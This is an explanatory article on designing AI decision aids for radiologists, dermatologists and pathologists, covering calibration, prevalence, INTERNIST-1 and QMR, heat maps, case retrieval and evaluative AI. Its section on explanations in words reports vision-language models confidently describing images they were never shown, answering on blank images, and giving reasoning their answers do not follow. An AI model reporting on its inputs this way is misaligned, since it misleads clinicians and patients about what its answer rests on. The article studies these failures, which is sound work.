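# Designing AI Decision Aids for Experts Who Interpret Images

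## Image classifiers, the experts who use them, and the "Greek oracle" model of advice

Radiologists, dermatologists and pathologists diagnose largely by looking at X-rays, moles and slices of tissue under a microscope. Many now work with software that analyses the same image and makes a suggestion. The software is a decision aid if a person still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Radiologists call someone who interprets images a reader, and the word fits the other specialists too.

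An accurate model does not necessarily make a good aid, because an expert who ignores it when it is right, or follows it when it is wrong, may be no better off. The argument over how to prevent this goes back to a diagnostic program for internal medicine that a group at the University of Pittsburgh began in the 1970s. The group later concluded that they had designed the program for the wrong role.

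### What a classifier computes

Most image aids use an image classifier, a model that maps an image to probabilities over a fixed list of labels. To build one, developers collect images, often many thousands, each with a label such as "melanoma" or "benign mole". The labels come from biopsies, later follow-up or the opinion of an expert panel. The model takes in each image as a grid of numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights. During training, a procedure compares each output with the label and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the training images, the developers fix the weights and test the model on images that weren't used in training.

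For a new photograph, the finished model might return 0.83 for melanoma and 0.17 for benign mole. In the usual design the probabilities sum to one, so the model divides them among the same labels even when the picture shows a condition missing from the list, or a coffee cup.

A clinic needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose a threshold score above which the aid raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of healthy images that do not. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes this tradeoff. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.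 It is 0.5 if the aid does no better than chance and 1 if every diseased image scores higher than every healthy one.

Because the area under the curve depends only on how the model ranks images, it can be excellent while the probabilities are badly off. Halving every output leaves the area unchanged, though a lesion that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4. The area therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the images to which a well-calibrated model gives 0.8 for melanoma, about 80% are melanomas. A clinician looking at one number for one patient depends on calibration at least as much as on the ranking.

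### Why most alarms can be false

Sensitivity and specificity also leave out how common the disease is. Suppose a screening programme runs an aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 images from a population in which 1% have the disease.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No disease | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The aid catches nine of the ten diseased cases. It also raises 99 false alarms, because it flags a tenth of a very large healthy group. Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

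Odds give the same result. Before anyone looks at the output, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. An alarm is nine times as likely on a diseased image as on a healthy one (90% against 10%), so after an alarm the odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. In a referral clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same aid produces 90 true alarms and 90 false ones per 1,000 images, so half of its alarms are right. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. In the screening programme, the aid is correct on 900 of 1,000 images, while a program that always returned "healthy" would be correct on 990.

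A change in prevalence upsets calibration by the same arithmetic. If half the training images showed disease, an output of 0.9 may have been correctly calibrated for that collection. In a population with 1% prevalence, where diseased and healthy images each look like their counterparts in training, the corrected probability is again about 8%.

This matters more for some users than for others. Van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, observed that a general practitioner relies heavily on how common a disease is, whereas a histopathologist looks for the closest match in form. Diagnosis depends less on prevalence and more on pattern as work passes from generalists to experts. A specialist may therefore read a high score as "this looks like melanoma" when it was meant as "this probably is melanoma", and the two meanings are very different in a screening population.

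### What the reader adds, and what reliance means

A classifier that takes only an image lacks much of the information the reader has. The patient's history may explain a suspicious density as the scar of an old operation. Last year's scan may show that a nodule has not grown. The reader also knows the consequences of the decision. A needless skin biopsy does little harm compared with a missed melanoma, while a needless lung operation does serious harm, so the sensible threshold for acting differs between the two. Models that take in text along with images can use some of this information if someone has written it down and supplied it. Much of the research on image aids used classifiers that could not take in text.

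Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model's output. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two ways it goes wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Researchers often attribute over-reliance to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, which experimenters have measured in readers of medical images. They often attribute under-reliance to algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when they would have taken the same advice from a colleague.

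The screening example shows why it is hard to set a general policy for how much to trust the aid. A reader who works through the 108 alarms soon learns that eleven in twelve are false. Discounting them is reasonable on average, but a reader who habitually dismisses them all discards nine true detections. On the other 892 images, the absence of an alarm is correct 891 times, which is an excellent reason to trust it, but a reader who trusts it completely sends one patient home with an undetected disease. Telling readers to trust the aid more, or to trust it less, only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Complementarity, in which expert and model together do better than either alone, depends on readers having some way to tell whether the aid is wrong in the case before them.

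### INTERNIST-1

An oracle is a decision aid that takes in a case and returns an answer, which the user can only accept or reject. The comparison with the oracles of ancient Greece came from two doctors who had worked on such a system.

The system was INTERNIST-1. Randolph Miller (not Tim Miller), one of those doctors, recounts its development in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (2010). Its medical knowledge came through Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine at Pittsburgh with a photographic memory. Other good clinicians brought him their hardest cases. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, had Myers think aloud while solving such cases and tried to turn the logic into a program. Miller joined in 1973 as a second-year medical student. The first version reasoned from the causes of disease, but it became hopelessly slow as the number of findings grew. After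 a year, the group dropped it for a more empirical approach.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program with profiles of more than 500 diseases, which had taken 15 person-years of work. Each profile listed the findings that occur in the disease, with two numbers for each finding. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding should suggest the disease, and the "frequency", from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease have the finding. Randolph Miller likens the evoking strength to a positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are right, 8% in the screening example) and the frequency to sensitivity. INTERNIST-1 therefore used rough, hand-entered versions of quantities that people now measure for classifiers.

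The program turned these numbers into points. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has an evoking strength of 1 and a frequency of 3, so its presence added 4 points to the disease's score and its absence subtracted 7. A more telling finding, a particular kind of protein clump in the liver biopsy, added 20. Each finding that a disease left unexplained subtracted up to 40 points, depending on how important it was to explain. The program then compared the leading disease with competitors that could account for the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest competitor, the program gave it as the diagnosis. Otherwise, it printed questions meant to separate the candidates and rescored the diseases after each small batch of answers.

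To consult the program, the doctor had to translate the case into terms from its vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, type them in, and then answer questions with "yes", "no" or "not available" until the program displayed a conclusion. The doctor could not enter a suspected diagnosis and have the program evaluate it.

INTERNIST-1's diagnoses were respectably accurate. Miller and his colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969, which included 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, the clinicians who had treated the patients got 28, and the experts invited by the hospital to discuss the cases got 35. The selection favoured the program, because the group had reviewed 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in its knowledge base. Its errors only partly overlapped with the doctors', and in seven instances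 it made a correct diagnosis that the treating clinicians or the discussant had missed. Its most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease, and it could not retract a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it. In their 1982 paper, Miller and his colleagues judged it not reliable enough for clinical use.

### The redesign, and the 1990 editorial

Pople tried to build a better oracle by working on successors that could represent time, anatomy and severity. That work lasted until Myers remarked that he had already spent a decade on the knowledge base and did not have another century left for the new one. Randolph Miller and Myers instead kept the knowledge base as it was and changed what a doctor could do with it.

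Miller gives practical reasons for the change. Analysing one case in INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time, and only people with an account at a computing facility at Stanford could run it directly. Personal computers could solve both problems. The group also had a reason of principle, as it had come to see that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. Doctors usually get stuck on a particular part of a case, so a program that redoes the whole case from the beginning is a slow way to help them.

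From the mid-1980s, the group therefore developed Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools that worked in seconds or minutes. At the first level, QMR was an electronic textbook that could list the findings most useful for confirming suspected lupus, or the diseases that most resemble gout. At the second level, it combined a few findings to suggest diagnoses. Given a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it ranked 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. The third level still offered a consultation like INTERNIST-1's.

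QMR's most lasting function criticised a diagnosis proposed by the user. It listed the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the unchecked findings that would be worth checking next. INTERNIST-1 had kept very similar lists for every disease under consideration, but used them to compute scores and choose questions as it worked towards its own diagnosis. QMR showed the lists to doctors so that they could test a diagnosis they had chosen.

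In a two-page editorial, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990), who wrote QMR together, argued that early developers had adopted too ambitious a model of diagnostic support, and that this had contributed to the poor acceptance of expert systems. Shortliffe's 1991 conference paper, *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, restated their complaints that the oracle model wasted the physician's own skills of observation and gave the user too little control over how the program's knowledge was applied to the case. In the slides of a talk, *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Randolph Miller (2002) called the replacement for the oracle model a "catalyst" and the clinician its "pilot". He also argued that researchers should evaluate the person and the system together, because a test of the system alone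 cannot settle whether it helps.

It is unclear how much the oracle model was to blame for the poor acceptance of these programs. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found few if any programs with an active role as consultants to physicians. But INTERNIST-1 was also slow, hard to access and, by its makers' own account, unreliable, and any one of these problems would have kept it out of clinics. QMR dropped the oracle model and removed most of the delay, but it was not widely adopted either. According to the medical news site HCPLive, several hundred physicians subscribed at its peak. Miller guesses that sales faltered because doctors lacked training; at demonstrations, he had seen that capable doctors could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture. Van Ginneken points to two further obstacles. Doctors had to retype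 data they had already recorded elsewhere, and a stand-alone program helps only those who think to consult it, which doctors who feel sure of a wrong diagnosis will not do.

The programs that did spread don't fit the editorial's thesis well. Miller's 2002 slides list small, focused applications that interpret electrocardiograms, blood gases and lung-function tests. These take in a measurement and return an interpretation, which is close to what an oracle does. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, had already noted that systems do best where the data arrive automatically, and that social, cultural and financial factors matter as much as technical ones. This history suggests that the oracle model was one handicap among several, and perhaps a minor one for narrow tasks with automatic input.

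Image aids resemble those narrow programs. The image is already digital, nobody has to type in findings, and the output arrives in seconds, so the most practical objections to INTERNIST-1 no longer apply. The objection about accuracy is also weaker now. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes modern reasoning models as far better than the older diagnostic programs. But the complaint about the user's position still applies. A radiologist who sees "malignant, 0.83" can accept or reject the figure but has little basis for choosing. Image classifiers are also harder to interpret than INTERNIST-1 was in 1982. Anyone could read the points it assigned to jaundice, but the millions of weights in an image classifier mean nothing to a reader. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) renews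 the complaint for current systems and argues that developers should support perception, reasoning and decision making instead of chasing superhuman performance.

There are now four competing views of what an aid should do. The recommend-and-explain view is that the model should give an answer, with reasons that let the expert check it. The evidence-only view is that the model should present evidence for and against the expert's own hypotheses and recommend nothing. The separate-judgement view is that the expert and the model should form their opinions independently, with a fixed procedure for handling disagreements. The fourth view is that design should start from the expert's work, so designers should find out how experts do their job, and where they need help, before deciding what the model should produce.

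## The view that the model should recommend an answer and explain it

In this view, the model should recommend an answer, as an oracle does, but also explain it. The expert still decides, and can check the explanation before accepting or rejecting the answer.

If a model is accurate, withholding its answer wastes the most useful thing it can produce. The model also gives a recommendation on every case, including those where the expert is confident but wrong. QMR could not help with those cases because doctors opened it only when they knew they were stuck. Tim Miller objects to giving recommendations at all, and the evidence-only view builds on his objection.

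The argument for adding reasons, as *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* puts it, is that they let users decide how far to trust the model on each case, instead of trusting or distrusting the technology as a whole. If this worked, a reader facing the 108 alarms in the screening example could dismiss the 99 false ones and keep the nine that matter. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, made explainability one of its six guiding principles. Similarly, under American law, some decision software is exempt from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. Image aids cannot use this exemption, however good their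 explanations are, because software that analyses a medical image always counts as a device.

How much an expert can check depends on what the display contains, and the common displays contain very different things.

### A label with a confidence score

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so a classifier usually gives each finding its own probability, and these probabilities need not sum to 1. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models of this kind on X-rays from a US government hospital. The last layer of each model produces a raw score z for each finding. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts that score to a number between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. The aid flags the finding if this number exceeds a threshold, which the developers choose using a separate set of images.

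A reader cannot check a score of 0.88 against the picture. Readers can learn from follow-up how often such scores are right, but that experience may not carry over to another hospital. When Chapagai and colleagues ran their models on X-rays from Stanford, one model still ranked images well for oedema (fluid in the lungs), with an area under the curve of 0.83, but at the old threshold it caught fewer than 1% of the oedema cases, compared with 42% at the original hospital. The label "no oedema" alone would not have alerted a Stanford radiologist to this problem.

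### Heat maps

A heat map colours the regions of the image that most raised the score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that researchers still use widely. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image in layer after layer. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned visual pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM turns the stack into a single overlay:

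1. Pick a class, such as "pneumonia", and take its raw score y.
2. For every cell (i, j) of every feature map Aₖ, compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), which is how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. At each position, multiply every map's value by its weight, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ(i, j)).
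5. Stretch the grid L to the size of the image and colour it.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1. A cell where the maps have values 3 and 1 gets 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and appears bright. A cell where they have values 0 and 4 gets 2×0 − 1×4 = −4, which is set to 0, so it stays blank.

The map's smooth colours hide how coarse it is. The convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues uses a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell spans a tenth of the X-ray's width and the map cannot trace the outline of a small nodule. The map also cannot show which feature of a region raised the score. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that their map could locate a cat in a photograph but did not make clear why the network had called it a "tiger cat". Likewise, a radiologist who sees a nodule highlighted for "malignant" does not learn whether its edge, size or density was responsible.

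The map is also not an independent check on the model's answer. Many networks compute the class score by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in those networks, the values in the map (before negative ones are set to zero) add up to a fixed multiple of the class score, apart from a constant. The map therefore only shows how the score is distributed over the image.

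Heat maps have helped developers find faults that recur across many images. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which showed that the network was partly sorting people by sex. After the group added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

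A reader has the harder task of telling from one map whether one answer is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain that information, using X-rays from the original hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' flags were wrong. For each flag, the group measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest rather than the borders of the picture. At the original hospital, a correct flag from the convolutional network had a more concentrated map than a wrong one 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. The model's confidence was higher for the correct flag 65% of the time. In Hanoi the figure for the maps rose to 62%, still below the figure for confidence. The maps did depend on what the network had learned, since they changed completely when the group scrambled its final layer. But a confident wrong flag comes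 from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and the study included no readers. A finer check, such as whether the map highlights the correct lung, would also mislead a radiologist. Among the convolutional network's correct flags at Stanford, the brightest point fell outside the area that radiologists had outlined 31% of the time, so a reader who rejected every flag with a misplaced map would discard almost a third of the correct ones. Readers would often have to decide whether to reject a flag because of its map. In the *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* study, radiographers disagreed with the heat map 45.8% of the time. Grad-CAM did even worse on the group's second model, a vision transformer (a newer design that processes the image as a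 sequence of patches), producing maps that were close to uniform.

*Evaluating Explainability* proposes judging heat maps separately on plausibility and fidelity, and then on whether they help people do the task. Plausibility is whether a map looks right to an expert, and fidelity is whether it reflects what the model computed, which experts can't judge by eye.

### Similar past cases

Similar-case retrieval shows the expert earlier images with known diagnoses. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to summarize an image. The network is trained to give similar embeddings to images with similar content. The software stores an embedding for every image in an archive, compares each new image's embedding with all of them, and displays the closest matches. It usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 when the two embeddings,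 treated as vectors u and v, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

*CheXtriev* (2026), a system for chest X-rays, adds a way to see which anatomical regions of a retrieved image contributed most to the match. It covers one region at a time, recomputes the similarity, and identifies the regions that lower it most when covered.

This display suits the way experts work. Van Ginneken observed that a histopathologist looks for the closest match in form, and here the expert can do that with real images whose diagnoses other doctors have established. The weakness is that the system may retrieve poor matches. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists scored chest CT scans that a system had retrieved as similar to a query. They gave 64.8% of the scans one of the top two marks on a five-point scale (53.2%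 for one radiologist, 76.4% for the other). A scan can also look similar overall but differ in the feature that matters. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) gives the example of a query about a widened aorta, for which a standard system returned a patient with small lymph nodes in the same part of the chest but no widening.

Retrieved cases may also have little to do with the recommendation shown beside them. If one network produces the label and another produces the embeddings used to find similar cases, those cases are evidence about the patient but do not explain the label.

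### Explanations in words

A vision-language model takes in an image with a question and writes a reply. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested two medical models, including LLaVA-Med. In LLaVA-Med, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small component called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on the image, the question and the words already written. This process does not ensure that what the reply says about the image is based on the image.

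A model's explanation can help produce its diagnosis only if the model writes the explanation first. To test whether reasons written first do influence the answer, Bhowal and colleagues changed one clinical detail in each model's written reasoning (such as "left" to "right") and had the model continue from the altered text to an answer. Where the change should have altered the answer, it did so 73.5% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. The written reasons usually influenced the answer, but in a large minority of these cases the answer did not follow from them. Both are open models, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

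Even when a model's reasons do shape its answer, they may not be based on the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, in text that read just like a description of a real image. Newer models may do this less, but the problem remains. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, used 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, each with an image, and sometimes replaced the image with a white rectangle. On 38 questions, a frontier model consistently gave the correct answer with or without the real image. In one run, it remarked on the blank image for 35 questions but still answered 29 of them confidently.

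Questioning the model does not reveal whether it used the image either. When Felizzi and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure, it changed its answer on 62.5% of questions with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. It kept its answer more often with the blank image, so a clinician who took a firm answer as a sign that the model had used the image would have been misled.

The expert can still check particular statements against the picture, and some aids produce statements meant to be easy to check. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an aid built around criteria that dermatologists already use. Software outlines the mole and compares it with its mirror image to measure asymmetry. It also measures the curvature of the border and the variation in colour. A language model turns these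 measurements, along with matching phrases such as "blue-gray areas", into a short report. Three dermatologists gave the system an average of 4.60 out of 5 for interpretability. A dermatologist can see whether a mole's border is irregular, but some harmless moles have irregular borders, so a true statement does not establish the diagnosis. The report also comes from a different model than the classification, so it can describe the mole correctly without giving the reason for the classification.

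### 2-factor retrieval

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a display that requires more of the expert. It shows the model's diagnosis with four images in which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis. The software picks these images by label, not by their resemblance to the patient's image. If the model's diagnosis is pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the reader has to decide whether the patient's X-ray belongs with four typical examples of it. A wrong diagnosis should be easy to notice because the X-ray won't match the examples. But a model often errs because the case looks like the wrong diagnosis, and then the examples will seem to match too.

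The group published its test in December 2024. Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays online, choosing from 14 options. Each physician saw three images with 2-factor retrieval, three with the label and an optional heat map, three with the label alone and three with no aid. The labels and heat maps came from a classifier published in 2017, and the researchers picked images so that the classifier was right on only two thirds of them. The last column below weights the results by that two-to-one mix of correct and incorrect labels.

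| Display | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | All cases (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-factor retrieval | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| Label and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Label alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No aid | 45% | 24% | 38% |

Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with 2-factor retrieval, but that figure covers only the cases where the model was right. On those cases, the advantage over the label alone is five points, and the 95% confidence intervals (57% to 81% and 51% to 76%) overlap so much that it could easily be chance. The typical images made no difference when the model was wrong, which is when a checking method is needed. The paper also reports larger benefits for radiologists and for physicians with low confidence, but these results come from small subgroups.

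The study gives stronger evidence for recommending an answer than for explaining it. A label without an explanation raised accuracy by 19 points when it was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The lack of measurable harm is weak evidence of safety, though, because the cases that the model got wrong were also hard for people, and physicians who scored 24% without help had little accuracy to lose.

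The closest later test, *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), retrieved images by resemblance. Four pathologists diagnosed 50 microscope slides unaided, and again a month later with the five most similar slides from an archive. Mean accuracy rose from 68% to 86%. Most of the gain came in grading liver cancer, where accuracy rose from 51% to 81%. In finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, it rose from 85% to 91%, although one pathologist went from 23 correct slides out of 25 to 22 while becoming more confident. These gains are much larger than those of 2-factor retrieval over a bare label, but this study compared retrieval with no aid at all. The unaided reading also always came first, so some of the improvement may be practice. Five retrieved slides that share a diagnosis amount to a recommendation,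 so without a group that saw only a label, the study cannot show how much the pathologists gained from comparing the images.

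## The view that the model should give evidence and leave the answer to the expert

On the evidence-only view, the model should give the expert evidence but not recommend an answer, with or without reasons. Tim Miller argued for this approach in 2023 and called it evaluative AI.

### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision, even when unsure of it, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you raise, and hardly ever offers an opinion. When Miller put the choice to an audience, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The vote shows that the idea is appealing but doesn't test whether it improves decisions. Miller also cites experiments in which participants least liked the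 designs that best reduced over-reliance.

One complaint about Bluster is that users can't control which options they get feedback on. Suppose a dermatologist suspects a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads, and the aid displays "melanoma" with reasons for that diagnosis. Even if the dermatologist can ask "why melanoma and not basal cell carcinoma?", the reply contains only the points in favour of melanoma, so the dermatologist never learns how good the case for basal cell carcinoma is.

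Miller also objects that recommendations cause fixation, where users look for support for one hypothesis and neglect the rest. A user who fixates on the model's answer over-relies on it, and one who fixates on a different answer may reject the model's answer when it is right.

Both complaints rest on an account of how experts think. A dermatologist who sees an odd mole thinks of a few things it could be, looks for signs that would support or rule out each one, and settles, perhaps provisionally, on the best fit. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abductive reasoning. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, who studied experts at work, describe something similar in their data/frame theory. A frame is a working explanation, such as "this is a melanoma". The expert uses it to decide which data to look for, and may adjust or drop it because of what the data show. Experts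 usually find their first few frames by intuition, which Miller regards as a strength that an aid should build on.

A recommendation with an explanation fits this process badly. The dermatologist is trying to explain the mole, but a heat map helps explain the model's output, which is a second thing to work out.

Miller also cites a 2003 thesis by J. W. Rudolph on trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This finding is a good reason for an aid to show negative evidence, which explained recommendations usually leave out. It is a weaker reason for withholding the recommendation, since an aid could recommend a diagnosis of melanoma and also list the signs against it. The case for withholding depends on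 the claim about fixation, but Miller concedes that the experiments showing how little people engage with explanations used lay participants with little at stake.

Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. Recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. By these criteria, evaluative AI is well suited to assessing a suspicious mole in a specialist clinic, but poorly suited to a screening programme in which each reader gets through a long queue of mostly normal images.

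### Turning an image into evidence

In the 1980s, doctors could use QMR to critique a proposed diagnosis in much this way, but they had to type in the findings. An image aid has to extract them from the picture. Developers can do this by splitting the classifier in two. The first part scores the image for concepts an expert would recognise, such as "irregular streaks", and the second part predicts a diagnosis from those scores alone. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck model.

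The aid then needs a measure of how strongly each concept counts for or against a diagnosis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, proposed an older statistical quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

weight(h : e) = log [ P(e given h) / P(e given not h) ].

The weight is positive if the evidence is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, negative if it is less common, and zero if it is equally common. Multiplying the odds by the ratio in the brackets, as in the screening example, is the same as adding the weight to the logarithm of the odds.

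Here is an example with invented numbers, in which every lesion is either a melanoma or an ordinary mole.

| Feature seen in the lesion | Share of melanomas with it | Share of moles with it | Ratio | Weight (base-10 log) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue-white veil | 30% | 3% | 10 | +1.0 |
| Regular pigmentation | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Suppose the clinic sees one melanoma for every 20 moles. A blue-white veil multiplies the odds of melanoma by 10, from 1:20 to 10:20, a probability of about 33%. Regular pigmentation then halves the odds to 5:20, a probability of 20%. The absence of a feature is also evidence, though often weaker. The veil is absent in 70% of melanomas and 97% of moles, a ratio of 0.72, so its absence lowers the odds of melanoma by only about a quarter.

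The weight of evidence is separate from the base rate. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a fever that doubles the odds of flu. A doctor can't infer from this how common flu is. In the same way, the weights measure only how much an image looks like melanoma, and the clinic can supply its own base rate, so a specialist is less likely to confuse "looks like melanoma" with "probably is melanoma."

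The separation is complete only when there are two possible diagnoses. With more, "not melanoma" covers several diagnoses, and the weight of the evidence depends on how common each one is. Suppose that 30% of seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths, also have the veil. If half of the lesions that are not melanomas are keratoses and half are moles, 16.5% of them have the veil, and the ratio drops from 10 to 1.8. The aid can avoid this by comparing melanoma with one other diagnosis at a time, which the method allows. The veil is then strong evidence for melanoma over a mole, but no evidence for melanoma over a keratosis.

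Adding up weights can also count the same evidence twice. If every lesion with a veil also has dark blotches, the blotches add no information once the veil is counted, but a simple sum would still multiply the odds by 10 twice. The correct procedure is to compute each weight given the features already counted, which gives the blotches a weight of zero. That requires estimates of how features occur together, which are hard to get for rare combinations. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses the simpler method, which treats the features as independent.

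They also suggest multiplying each weight by a number for how much the expert thinks the feature matters. In their example, a model gives a large weight to dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion. The clinician knows that hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis and can in effect set its multiplier to zero. The clinician couldn't do this with a single score of 0.83 for melanoma, because the contribution of the hair is mixed in with everything else.

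Clinicians may not find these numbers natural. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who used a tool based on the method. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, even though they had more statistical training than most doctors. One remedy is to replace the numbers with verbal grades from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour".

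### Two prototypes for skin lesions

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, combine these parts in a web application called EvaSKan. The user uploads a dermatoscopic image (a magnified photograph of a skin lesion) and picks one of seven diagnoses. The application then lists the features it has found. For each feature, it marks the relevant part of the image, shows five training images with the same feature, and gives a number showing how strongly the feature counts for or against the chosen diagnosis. To test a rival diagnosis, the user selects it and runs the application again.

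EvaSKan comes in two versions. One uses 12 named concepts, such as "regular pigmentation". The developers taught it each concept with 50 images that show the concept and 50 that do not. The other version finds recurring visual patterns by itself, which appear as "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", so the user has to work out from example images what each pattern is. Naming the concepts makes the evidence easier to read, but it limits the model to features that somebody has labelled. The unnamed patterns might include something useful that dermatologists have no word for, or something irrelevant.

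The classifier lost little accuracy when it was rebuilt. On 140 test images, 20 for each diagnosis, the best original network had an F1 score of 80.3 out of 100. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right. The rebuilt versions of that network scored 80.6 with unnamed concepts and 79.5 with named ones. For the other two networks tested, the rebuilt versions scored one to four points lower than the originals. A rebuilt version with seven concepts matched a network that used 2,048 internal features.

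These scores measure only the diagnoses, though Le and colleagues take them as a sign that the evidence is accurate. A model can reach the right diagnosis while identifying the wrong features. That risk is greater here because the main image collection had no concept labels, so the named concepts came from a different collection. The weights also depend on an artificial mixture of diseases. The training set had 1,000 images of each diagnosis, so moles made up only a sixth of the images that were not melanoma. In a clinic where most lesions are moles, the same feature could deserve a very different weight. The developers left evaluation by dermatologists for later.

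EvaSKan lets the user choose the hypothesis but not correct the evidence. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that allows both. The prototype is built on a concept bottleneck model and follows Klein's theory closely, with separate controls for the evidence, the list of hypotheses, and the links between them.

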